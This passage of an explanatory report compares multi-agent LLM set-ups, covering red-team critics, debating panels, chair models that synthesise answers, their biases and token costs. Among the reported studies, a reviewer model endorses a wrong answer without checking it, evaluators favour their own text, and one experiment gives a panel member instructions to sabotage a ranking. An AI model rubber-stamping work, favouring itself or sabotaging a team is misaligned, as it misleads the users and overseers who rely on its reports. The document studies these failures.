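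Human judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. They started below 50 per cent partly because, by design, about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of those beliefs, but the final score was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single adviser gave no improvement. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. A debate that helps a human reader may therefore not help a model judge.

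### When the red team objects to something correct

Two measures describe how well a red team finds faults. Precision is the share of its objections that are valid, and recall is the share of the real faults that it finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{valid objections}}{\text{all objections}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real faults found}}{\text{all real faults}}$$

Suppose a draft contains five faults. An eager red team raises 12 objections, of which four are valid and identify different faults. Its precision is 4/12, or 33 per cent, and its recall is 4/5, or 80 per cent. A cautious red team raises two objections, both valid and about different faults, so its precision is 100 per cent but its recall is 40 per cent. The eager team is more useful when the draft recommends a drug dose, because missing a fault is worse than checking eight false objections. In a routine email,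 the faults may matter less than the time spent checking objections.

*MMPCBench* (2026) tested seven models on faulty and valid inputs. Models that found more of the errors could also raise more false alarms, while conservative models were more precise.

False alarm rates vary widely between models and tasks. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), five models checked 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B wrongly reported a defect in seven of them (47 per cent), Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five (33 per cent) and o1-preview in one (7 per cent), while the other two models raised no false alarms. The differences were not statistically significant.

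*ACT as Human* (2025) provides much larger counts from models that looked for wrong labels on images and other data. False alarms made up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of all items in each dataset. These percentages don't give the critics' precision, which also depends on how many real errors they flagged. On one set of about 50,000 images, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2,805 of its own labels, and the best critic running on a different model wrongly flagged 2,692, so switching models reduced false alarms by only 4 per cent.

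Unchecked AI reports of software faults can be wrong far more often than right. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), AI-generated reports helped push the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent at curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. The project permanently ended its payments for reports of security flaws.

Some false objections come from missing context. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes models that rejected correct code because it used functions they hadn't been shown, including some from Java's standard library. Other objections concerned qualities unrelated to whether the code worked. A few objections were correct and only looked false because the tests used to mark the code had missed a real bug.

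Other objections look expert but are wrong. In one example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly counted 17 circles in a geometry problem. The reviewer then claimed that some of the circles must coincide, citing the nine-point circle, a real result about triangles that did not support the objection. The first model gave in and changed its answer to 7. This example shows how a false objection can do harm, but not how often this happens, because the paper's examples were chosen for clarity.

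### How can a designer limit false objections?

The simplest remedy is to let the red team report that it found no fault. A red team told to list three problems can't respond correctly to a sound answer. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the solver, and in the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The experiment didn't include a critic that was forced to disagree, so it can't show how much the freedom to agree contributed.

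A red team that is allowed to approve an answer can do so without checking it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* describes a reviewer that restated a solution in polished language and endorsed its final answer of 6, although the correct answer was 133. A report of "no fault found" should therefore list what the red team checked, such as the calculations it repeated and the sources it opened.

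Another remedy is to require evidence that someone else can check. For code, the red team can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the system can run the program on that input. For a report, the red team can quote the sentence in the source that contradicts the draft, and a simple program can confirm that the sentence appears there. The quotation may still be irrelevant, so the judge has to decide whether it supports the objection.

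Adding more reviewers is a poor substitute for a practical test. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a report of a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

A designer has to test the red team on drafts with known faults to find out whether these measures work, because ordinary use doesn't show this. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that in 41 of 522 sessions, users found errors that the system's critics had missed. It could not count how often the critics rejected sound work, because nobody had recorded whether the work was correct before the critics asked for changes. The paper suggests using a separate set of labelled examples to measure this.

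A designer can make a test set by planting faults in drafts. Suppose people have carefully checked 20 drafts, and the designer adds one fault to each of ten. The red team finds seven of the ten faults, so its recall is 70 per cent. It also raises a false objection to two of the ten clean drafts. Seven of its nine objections are therefore valid, which makes its precision on the test 78 per cent.

That precision would not carry over to ordinary use if faults were rarer there. If only 10 of every 100 real drafts had a fault, the same red team would find 7 of them and object to about 18 of the 90 clean drafts. Its precision would then be

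$$\frac{7}{7 + 18} = 28\%$$

The red team would be no worse than before, but most of its objections would be false. The same thing happens when the blue team moves to a better base model and makes fewer mistakes, so a designer should repeat the calculation after an upgrade.

The planted faults also need to resemble the mistakes the blue team makes. A red team that spots a wrong date in the heart-drug report may still miss that the trial included nobody over 75.

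## How can the chair lose a correct answer?

A chair loses a correct answer when a member supplies it and the final text omits or weakens it. Suppose a user asks whether the invented heart-drug trial included patients over 75. Three members answer yes, and the fourth, which has read the trial report, correctly answers no. The chair might adopt the majority's answer. It might also blend the four answers into "the trial included only a few patients over 75". That sounds careful, but it is false, and no member gave that answer.

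In *PoTRE*, Kankariya and Arık (2026) measured how often a chair chooses the right answer when an agent has given it but a wrong answer has more support. They gave four agents up to 2,500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. The agents ran on one base model but reasoned in different ways, such as planning in stages or revising a draft with a critic. A majority vote fails in every case where a wrong answer has more support. The chair, which also read the agents' reasoning, recovered the right answer in fewer than half of these cases with every model tested: 41 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 with Gemini 3 Flash, 30 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 with DeepSeek V3.2.

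The paper reports a "net accuracy gain" of 2.1 to 2.4 per cent from these recoveries. That figure is the number of recovered answers divided by the total number of questions (58 out of 2,500 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). It doesn't subtract the questions on which the chair overruled a correct majority, so the real advantage over a vote may be smaller.

### Following the majority

A chair has a good reason to follow the majority, which is usually right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) covers 1,754 debates, of which 686 ended in a split. Siding with the minority every time would have rescued 175 correct answers and lost 511. If a chair rescues a share $r$ of the 175 and wrongly overturns a share $w$ of the 511, it beats a majority vote only when

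$$175\,r > 511\,w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{r}{w} > 2.9$$

GPT-4o, which read the debates as a judge, rescued 70 answers (a share of 0.40) and lost 94 (a share of 0.18). The ratio of those shares was only 2.2, so the panel would have done better with a simple vote. The paper's own method uses a small statistical program to decide when to overturn the majority. It rescued only 22.3 per cent of the correct minority answers, but it made few wrong changes and raised accuracy by about 1.7 points.

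Rescue rates also vary widely between tests. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics, a judge kept 89.6 per cent of the correct majority answers but rescued only 6.7 per cent of the correct minority ones. On competition problems, it rescued 72.7 per cent. That higher figure probably comes from few cases, because overall accuracy on those problems was about the same with judges as with a vote.

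In those experiments, a judge picks an answer. A chair that writes a new one could in principle do better by repairing a solution that is nearly right. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Majority is not always right*. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, attempted each competition problem eight times. Another copy, warned in its prompt that any, all or none of the eight solutions might be correct, then read them and wrote a final one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

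| Competition | Majority vote | Chair with a prompt only | Chair after training | At least one of the eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |

With only a prompt, the chair beat the majority vote on two of the four competitions and lost on the other two. After training, it beat the vote on all four. Zhao and colleagues rewarded the chair for correct final answers, training it on every group of solutions in which the majority was wrong and half as many in which the majority was right. When they left out the groups with a correct majority, the chair scored 64.2 on AIME 2024, hardly better than without training, so a chair apparently needs practice at accepting a majority as well as overruling one.

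Some chairs follow the majority because they are instructed to. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reprints a prompt from Cognitive Kernel-Pro, a framework for AI agents, in which the model is instructed to choose the result most consistent with the others by default. The model may exclude results that are clearly unreasonable, but a wrong answer such as "yes, the trial included patients over 75" can seem reasonable, so the model might not exclude it.

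### Splitting the difference

On a ranking task, a compromise can be the average of the members' answers. If an expert correctly places an item 13th and three other members place it 5th, the average is 7th, six places off.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found teams of models making compromises of this kind. Four members discussed how to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One member, the expert, had the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The researchers measured error as the total number of places by which a ranking differed from NASA's. After four rounds, the team's error was 78.7 per cent higher than the expert's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 81.8 per cent higher when the prompt named the expert and urged the others to defer. Failing to recognise the expert was therefore not the team's main problem.

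In one transcript, the expert refused to rank a heating unit higher, partly because spacesuits already control temperature. Another member praised the argument but proposed 8th place as a compromise. On two of three tasks, the more often non-experts suggested a middle position, the further the team fell behind its expert. The correlation was 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on a task about electing a student president, but it was not statistically significant on a third task, about survival at sea. Compromising did have one benefit, which was that the team's result hardly suffered when a member had instructions to sabotage the ranking.

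These teams had no chair. The members talked freely and then voted. For the ranking tasks, the teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models. A chair that receives four rankings could average them in the same way, but applying the finding to chairs is an inference.

The study's reported loss of up to 41.1 per cent on standard AI benchmarks compares a team with an ideal team that is right whenever any member is right, rather than with its best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ideal team scored 47.5 per cent, the actual team 28.0 and the best single member 29.0. Over five benchmarks of 100 problems each, teams scored within two points of their best member on four and 10.5 points behind on the fifth. When Pappu and colleagues told the team which member was strongest on each problem, it beat the best single member on four of the five. No working system has this information,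 but the result suggests that models can defer to an expert on some tasks.

### Favouring its own writing

LLM Council's chair is also a member, so one of the answers it reads is its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) is the classic evidence that this matters. All three models tested could tell their own text from other text more than half the time without special training. When further training made models better or worse at recognising their own text, their preference for it rose or fell in proportion.

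That link explains why anonymising answers is only a partial defence, since it leaves their style intact. Goel and colleagues' results for similar models suggest that a chair may also favour an answer close to its own, including one from a model in its own family, without recognising the author.

Later work questioned how large the bias is. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) objects that many earlier experiments used the same models as judges and authors. Each judge therefore faced a different set of rivals, which obscures the cause of its preferences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measures did not separate bias from answer quality. Suppose a model writes the better answer in 80 of 100 pairs and prefers its own answer in 90. Compared with an even split, it seems to favour itself in 40 pairs too many, but the true excess is 10.

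All this evidence concerns models that score or compare finished texts. A chair writing a synthesis might show the bias differently, for example by starting from its own answer and adding small parts of the others. One experiment suggests that the bias is not overwhelming. In *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026), Claude Sonnet merged answers from three other models and then served as one of three judges of the result. Sonnet gave its own syntheses a win rate of only 23.4 per cent against answers by Claude Opus working alone. The other two judges gave them 13.1 and 34.5 per cent. But Opus belongs to the same family as Sonnet, so a family preference could have worked against the syntheses.

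### Favouring the first or longest answer

If a chair gives extra weight to the first or longest answer, a short correct answer in fourth place is at a disadvantage. The best-known evidence of both biases comes from judges, and researchers now mostly try to remove them. Maryanskyy and colleagues randomised the order in every comparison. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, alternated the order and limited the texts to 100 words. These precautions make the results fairer, but the results then don't show how much order and length would sway a current chair without them.

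It is also uncertain whether judges' biases carry over to a chair. A judge that prefers long answers may pick a long answer over a better short one, but a chair can include both. The preference would therefore do harm mainly where the two answers conflict, or where the long one sets the structure of the synthesis and the short one becomes an aside.

A designer can add a length bias by accident. When several reasonable results tie, the Cognitive Kernel-Pro prompt tells the model to choose the best formatted and most detailed one. In the heart-drug example, "no, nobody over 75 took part" would lose such a tie to three paragraphs about the benefits for older patients.

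### Turning a conflict into one confident paragraph

Sometimes the correct response is that the evidence conflicts or that reasonable people disagree. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* tests whether models still give that kind of answer when their role changes. Radharapu and colleagues collected about 900 questions without a consensus answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answered the questions directly and could call them debatable. In another role, each model compared two texts arguing opposite sides and could declare a tie.

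All five models were less neutral when they compared two texts than when they answered directly. In debates, a judge's neutrality changed little when different models argued, so the judge's own tendencies seemed to matter more than the arguments. However, the judges had to consider qualities such as relevance and depth, so a judge could pick the better-written text as the winner without agreeing with its conclusion.

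A chair compares answers, as the less neutral judges did, but it also writes prose, as the more neutral answering models did, so these results don't predict how neutral a chair will be. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o tended to choose a side unless the prompt included neutrality as an option. This suggests that a chair's prompt should explicitly allow the answer "the members disagree and the evidence doesn't settle it."

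*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the effect of such permission on judges deciding whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. When they could answer only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", they took a side in more than 84 per cent of the cases where the evidence conflicted. With "conflicting" as a fourth verdict, the rate fell to 9.8 per cent on the same set of claims. Adding more judges didn't help. With three verdicts, a vote among three judges took a side in 88.7 per cent of conflicting cases, compared with 84.0 per cent for one judge, mostly because all three leaned towards taking sides. The judges chose from fixed verdicts, whereas a chair writing a paragraph can hide a conflict in subtler ways.

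One way the chair can lose a correct answer is by omitting a disputed claim. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a chair to omit such a claim, or mark it as uncertain, if the members' answers don't settle the matter. Marking the claim warns the reader. But if the chair omits it, the user who asked about patients over 75 receives a fluent account of the trial that never mentions that age group, and the one correct answer is lost along with the three wrong ones.

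### An outside chair and a shuffled order

Using a chair that wrote none of the answers takes one more model but no extra call, since some model has to write the synthesis anyway. *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for research in machine-learning theory, uses such a chair. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro write separate drafts and criticise one another's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then combines the drafts, and must address each disagreement and give a reason for its choice. This chair is still from the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, so a model from a fourth developer would be safer.

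Independence alone doesn't make a good chair. Sonnet hadn't written any of the answers in Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment either, and its syntheses did badly. The experiment had no chair that was also a member, so it can't show how much independence helps.

Shuffling the answers takes no extra calls, but it only randomizes which answer benefits from order bias, so a single synthesis is still biased. To cancel the bias on one question, the system would have to run the chair several times with the answers in different orders and compare the results. With four answers, giving each a turn in first place takes four calls instead of one. Radharapu and colleagues did this for debates by averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders, which is easy with verdicts but much harder with four different essays from the chair.

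### Selecting before merging

A chair that first picks the best answer can't dilute it with weaker ones. Maryanskyy and colleagues compared selecting with merging on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing a policy. Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer, and then either a panel of judges chose the best one or Sonnet merged all three. The researchers compared each result with a single answer from Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means no difference.

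| Arrangement | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges select one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Chair merges all three | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges had also made the selections, so they were partly grading their own choices. The independent figures come from two other models and are more trustworthy. The researchers left out a third model, GPT-4o-mini, which declared a tie in 99.6 per cent of its comparisons. With the independent judges, the gap shrinks by about half but remains large. Both columns record what models prefer, which isn't always what is correct.

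The study also gives a formula for when a mixed panel is worth selecting from. Let $M$ be the average quality of the members' answers, $O$ the average quality of the best answer to each question, and $\mu$ the quality of the best model on its own. If a selector captures a share $s$ of the gap between $M$ and $O$, the mixed panel beats the best model when

$$s > s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

For example, if $M$ is 70, $O$ is 85 and $\mu$ is 75, the selector must capture more than a third of the gap. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that merging captures almost none of the gap, which is a strong assumption given how well merging did in Wang and colleagues' Mixture-of-Agents.

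Other evidence also favours merging for long reports. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares a model that writes a new answer from several research attempts with a version that adopts the best attempt unchanged. Merging did much better on open-ended research, where different attempts had different strengths. The difference was smaller on searches for a particular fact, where an attempt was usually clearly right or wrong. Selection therefore suits the question about patients over 75 better, while merging is better for a full report on the drug.

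Selection by a panel takes more computation than synthesis by a chair. Three judges comparing three answers in pairs make nine comparisons, while a chair can write a synthesis in one call. A compromise is to rank the answers first and merge only the best few, as the older system LLM-Blender does. Maryanskyy and colleagues discuss that design but didn't test it.

### Checking the disputed claim

Selecting and merging both rely on the chair's judgement, whereas a check can settle the dispute. Yang and colleagues propose a method called AgentAuditor, which splits each member's reasoning into steps and groups matching steps into a tree. Where the branches diverge, a model compares the next few steps of each branch for errors of fact, logic or calculation. In a word problem about pizza, it rejected one branch for mixing quantities from different pizza sizes and another for counting someone called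 Kate, who wasn't in the problem.

On school mathematics, AgentAuditor recovered 65.4 per cent of correct minority answers, compared with 6.7 per cent for the ordinary judge, and kept 97.3 per cent of correct majority answers. It used 973 tokens per question instead of 1,762 because the model read only the disputed passages. That count excludes the checking model's special training.

Running code is a stronger check where the task allows it. For the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Kankariya and Arık's system tests proposed rules against the examples supplied with each puzzle. With Gemini 3 Flash, 53 of the 120 puzzles were solved by at least one agent and 46 by the final system. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 102 were solved by at least one agent and 94 by the final system. Most of the correct answers therefore survived with these two models. The reported results for a third, Gemini 3 Pro, are inconsistent,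 with the final system solving 31 of a possible 56 puzzles in one place and 40 in another.

A chair can undo this protection by writing a new answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes judges that may combine parts of several failed solutions. They write the resulting grid directly, without code that a program could test, so an arithmetic slip can go unnoticed. Any synthesis that differs from every member's answer needs its own check.

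For a factual dispute, the chair can do the equivalent by opening the source. One lookup in the trial report would settle the question about patients over 75, regardless of the vote. More disputed claims would require more lookups, and the experiments on mathematics and puzzles don't show how reliably a chair would find the right passage or interpret it correctly.

### The minority report

If the chair can't settle a dispute, it can record the losing view. *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes Meta Council, a system that requires a "Dissenting Views" section in every synthesis. The section lists each dissent with the dissenting member's name, weight on the panel and stated confidence. It adds little text and requires no new work from the members.

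Liu, who developed the system, compares whole methods of combining answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of the dissent section. On 20 legal questions, the synthesis chose the correct option 50 per cent of the time, while taking the most confident member's answer was correct 75 per cent of the time. On 20 software questions, the figures were 50 and 80 per cent. Including a dissent section evidently doesn't stop the main text from being wrong. The synthesis also had an average confidence of exactly 0.50 in every free-text comparison, which looks more like a default value than a useful estimate.

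Requiring dissent also has the weakness of a red team that must always object. Meta Council's members must list points on which a reasonable expert might disagree with them, even if they have no real doubts. A better rule would require a minority report only when members gave different answers. The report would state the minority's answer, the best evidence for it and what would settle the question.

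Who writes the report also matters. *Living constitutions* (2026), which discusses how to record dissent in documents that govern AI models, argues that the same body should draft the majority and minority texts, because a minority text drafted by a different body will be worse written and will lose for that reason. The proposal is untested, and it fits a chair imperfectly, because a chair that has misunderstood the minority will also misstate it. The dissenting member could check the wording, which would take one more model call.

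A more detailed record can come with worse answers. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* describes a system that saves the analyst's notes before the writer starts, so a reviewer can see where a detail was kept, qualified or dropped. On an exploratory set of 68 tasks, its answers scored 1.69 points lower than those from a system that merged the models' answers directly (95 per cent interval, 0.62 to 2.80).

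The original answers already exist, so showing them to the user needs no further model calls, but reading them takes time. Liu cites experiments by Tsuchiya and colleagues in which people relied too heavily on panels of AI advisers that agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. This supports keeping dissent visible, though seeing a dissenting adviser is different from having to open a tab to find one. A user who reads only the synthesis will still believe that the trial included patients over 75, so the disagreement should appear beside the answer, with a link to the trial report.

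## Does a panel beat one model at the same cost?

On questions with one checkable answer, a panel usually does no better than a vote among repeated answers from one model on the same budget. Much of the apparent advantage of panels comes from comparing them with a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a panel had beaten a single answer. In 53 of them, the panel did no better than a vote among several separate answers. The evidence on reports and advice is thinner, and some of it favours panels.

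### What makes a test fair?

A panel should have to beat its best member, since that is the model a user would otherwise choose. If four members score 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent alone, a panel that scores 80 is five points above their average but ten points below the best member.

A fair comparison also gives the panel's best member the same budget as the whole panel. For questions whose answers can be counted, the usual way to use that budget is to sample the model repeatedly and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for comparing results when the budgets are unequal. A panel can claim a lead only if it beats a baseline with at least as large a budget, and a baseline that scores as well with the same budget or a smaller one shows that the panel has no lead.

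Even then, a panel's lead might not come from discussion, since members may change their answers just from answering again or reading more text. Like Bertalanič and Fortuna, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore includes a placebo, which replaces each peer's message with one of the same length about a different question. If the panel does as well with the placebo, the content of the messages didn't help.

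Council members often have different personas or prompts, so a test of how councils reach decisions also needs to control for that variety. An open-source project by andybhall (2025), cited in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, does this in comparing seven ways of governing a council on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Its baselines are sample-and-vote and answers from varied personas or prompts, so a gain from variety alone wouldn't count as a gain from governance.

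### Why do tokens grow faster than calls?

A four-member council like Karpathy's makes nine calls. Suppose the question is 100 tokens long, and every answer, review and synthesis is 500. Not counting instructions, the council processes the following numbers of tokens:

| Stage | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 4 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Reviews with rankings | 4 | 8,400 | 2,000 |
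| Synthesis | 1 | 4,100 | 500 |
| Total | 9 | 12,900 | 4,500 |

One model answering once reads 100 tokens and writes 500, for a total of 600. The council makes nine times as many calls but uses 17,400 tokens, 29 times as many. Most of the extra tokens come from reading, because each of the four reviewers reads all four answers. Doubling the council to eight members raises the calls from 9 to 17 but nearly triples the tokens, to 50,200.

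Developers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. If a token read costs a fifth as much as a token written, the council costs about 14 times as much as a single answer. A fair sample-and-vote baseline would then sample about 14 answers, not four or nine.

Debates grow in the same way. If $K$ members write in each of $T$ rounds and read only their peers' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

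$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers, where $r$ is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes. With five members, three rounds and $r = \frac{1}{2}$, the debate makes 15 calls and costs as much as 35 separate answers. If members reread the whole history every round, the figure rises to 52.5.

According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times the tokens of a single model, but large panels can use far more. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, ten copies of Qwen debating hard arithmetic problems used 18,240 tokens per problem, compared with 207 for a single answer. On difficult general-knowledge questions, one Qwen told to work carefully and check itself scored 66.7 per cent with 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7 per cent with 17,401.

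Reading can also take up space that a model could use to think. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes this argument formally. Give each model a budget of $W$ tokens, of which the question and other fixed text take up $q + c$. If $n$ members exchange messages of $m$ tokens, the space left for each member's own reasoning is

$$\text{vote: } W - q - c \qquad\qquad \text{debate: } W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

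If each of four members has a budget of 4,000 tokens and fixed text takes up 500, a voter has 3,500 left for reasoning. A debater who also reads a 400-token message from each of the other three has 2,300. Debate therefore can't beat a vote if extra space never hurts and members learn nothing from their peers' messages. The dispute is over the second condition. A message containing an idea the reader would not have had may help more than the reasoning space it takes up.

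Besides the cost of its tokens, a council adds delay because its three stages run one after another. But a panel may save money elsewhere, as when MAI-DxO's five simulated doctors ordered cheaper medical tests.

### Debate against a vote

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), one of the first broad comparisons, tested GPT-3.5 on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. It recorded the dollar cost of each method but did not hold cost equal across them. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best debate set-up scored 64 per cent and sample-and-vote scored 60 per cent. Medprompt, a cheaper method that combines worked examples with several separate answers, scored 65 per cent.

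Those scores come from the best of many settings tried on the same questions, which favors methods with more settings to adjust. Smit and colleagues also chose each method's settings on some datasets and tested them on others. Sample-and-vote and Medprompt did best on the medical questions. On the other questions, a single model beat every method except sample-and-vote and the two-sided debate from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking*. That debate was sensitive to its prompts. In its original form, it did worse on average than its first answer, because the second side contradicted correct answers too. After the researchers adjusted how far the sides should agree, it could beat every method without debate.

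In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion by taking a vote on the members' first answers, before any of them had read another's. This vote always takes less compute than the full debate because it skips the discussion rounds. They ran five copies of a small model on seven tests and compared several debate formats, each with two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

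| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best debate among equals | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Best debate with a central model | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote scored higher than the debate with both models, but for Qwen the whole lead came from one test, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99.0 per cent and the debate 76.0. On the other six tests, the two methods were practically level, and debate did slightly better on some, including common-sense questions (85.7 against 83.0). For Llama, the vote still led by about two points without the arithmetic test.

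The central model in the third row resembles a chair because it reads the members' responses and writes an updated one each round. With both base models, this format did worse on average than a single answer. This suggests that small models may make poor chairs, though a chair that synthesises the responses only once, as in LLM Council, might do less harm.

Choi and colleagues also found ways to improve the debates. In one version, a member whose answer matched the majority kept it in the next round. This raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below the vote without debate. In another version, the program used the answer key to stop members from abandoning correct answers, and accuracy rose above 82 per cent. Debate can therefore beat a vote by a wide margin if the program can identify which answers to keep, but a working system has no answer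 key.

### Can discussion raise expected accuracy?

Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, discussion alone leaves a member's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. They represent a member's belief as a count for each possible answer. The member answers at random in proportion to its counts, then adds one to an answer's count each time it reads that answer. If $a$ is the count for the right answer, $A$ the total count, and $c$ of the $C$ answers it reads are right, its belief becomes

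$$p_t = \frac{a + c}{A + C} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{earlier rounds}] = p_{t-1}$$

A member with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. If it reads five answers from members with the same belief, three are right on average, so its new belief is on average still $(6+3)/(10+5) = 0.6$. Some debates will move the member towards the truth and others away from it, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A vote, by contrast, combines several beliefs that lean slightly the right way into a more reliable decision.

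The equality holds only if a member's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the member itself. The model also counts answers without weighing the arguments for them, so a valid proof influences a member no more than a guess does. The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. In the tests, members' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. But discussion should help if members can recognise a right answer more easily than they can find one.

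Logic puzzles are a good place to look for that effect, because a member that can't find the solution may still be able to check whether someone else's fits every statement in the puzzle. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, teams work out which characters always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. On puzzles with six characters, members' average accuracy rose from 27.1 per cent before the debate to 55.6 per cent afterwards, whereas a martingale would imply no expected change. The accuracy of the team's combined answer rose even more, from 6.0 to 46.7 per cent.

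The 6.0 per cent is a poor baseline, though. The system votes on each character separately, so two weak members can spoil a strong member's complete solution. Even the average member did over four times as well alone. The debate was also expensive, taking 42 calls for six characters. A three-member team makes three initial proposals, discusses and revises its view of each character in turn, and gives three final answers. A stronger model such as GPT-5 could also break ties. The experiment shows that the members improved during the debate, but it doesn't compare them with the best member trying again for the same cost.

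### Tests with matched budgets

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) makes such a comparison across 23 small models. Three members debated for three rounds, and the control took a majority vote over nine separate answers. The debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common sense, but had no advantage over the majority vote. The control used the same number of answers as the debate but involved less reading, because the debaters had to reread a growing transcript. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent after one round to 87.2 after two, then stayed flat through the fifth.

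Sajjadi Mohammadabadi matched the number of tokens instead, using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7 per cent, using 19,571 tokens per question. Sampling 16 answers and taking a vote scored 58.1 per cent, using 13,982. The difference could be due to chance, but the test makes a debate advantage of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. When the copies received placebo messages about other questions, the debate still scored 55.0 per cent, so the real messages added little. A Mixture-of-Agents system scored 7.2 points lower than sample-and-vote with the same number of tokens.

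The debate also made agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. It ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4 per cent of questions, while five separate answers were unanimously wrong on 2.4 per cent.

Discussion can help more when members hold different information, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested. Five copies of Llama had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. Debate chose the right candidate 18.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for a vote over 30 separate answers at nearly the same cost. Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time, and one copy that saw all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time with about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. The debating members mentioned all six further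 facts in only 6 per cent of cases. If a designer can put all the documents into one prompt, a panel with divided information has to beat a single model that sees everything.

The best result for panels comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested many set-ups on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with Llama 3.1 70B in every role, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3 per cent, the best sample-and-vote set-up 68.7, the best debate 70.0 and the best Mixture-of-Agents 71.4.

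Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over sample-and-vote is weak evidence that debate is better. Mixture-of-Agents' 2.7-point lead is more substantial, and Wunderlich and colleagues saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. But the scores are the best each method reached within a limit on computing time, rather than scores at equal computing time. Sample-and-vote stopped improving at about ten answers. Debate and Mixture-of-Agents also have more settings to vary, which gives them more chances of a lucky high score. The computing times are theoretical estimates, so they may not match a customer's bill.

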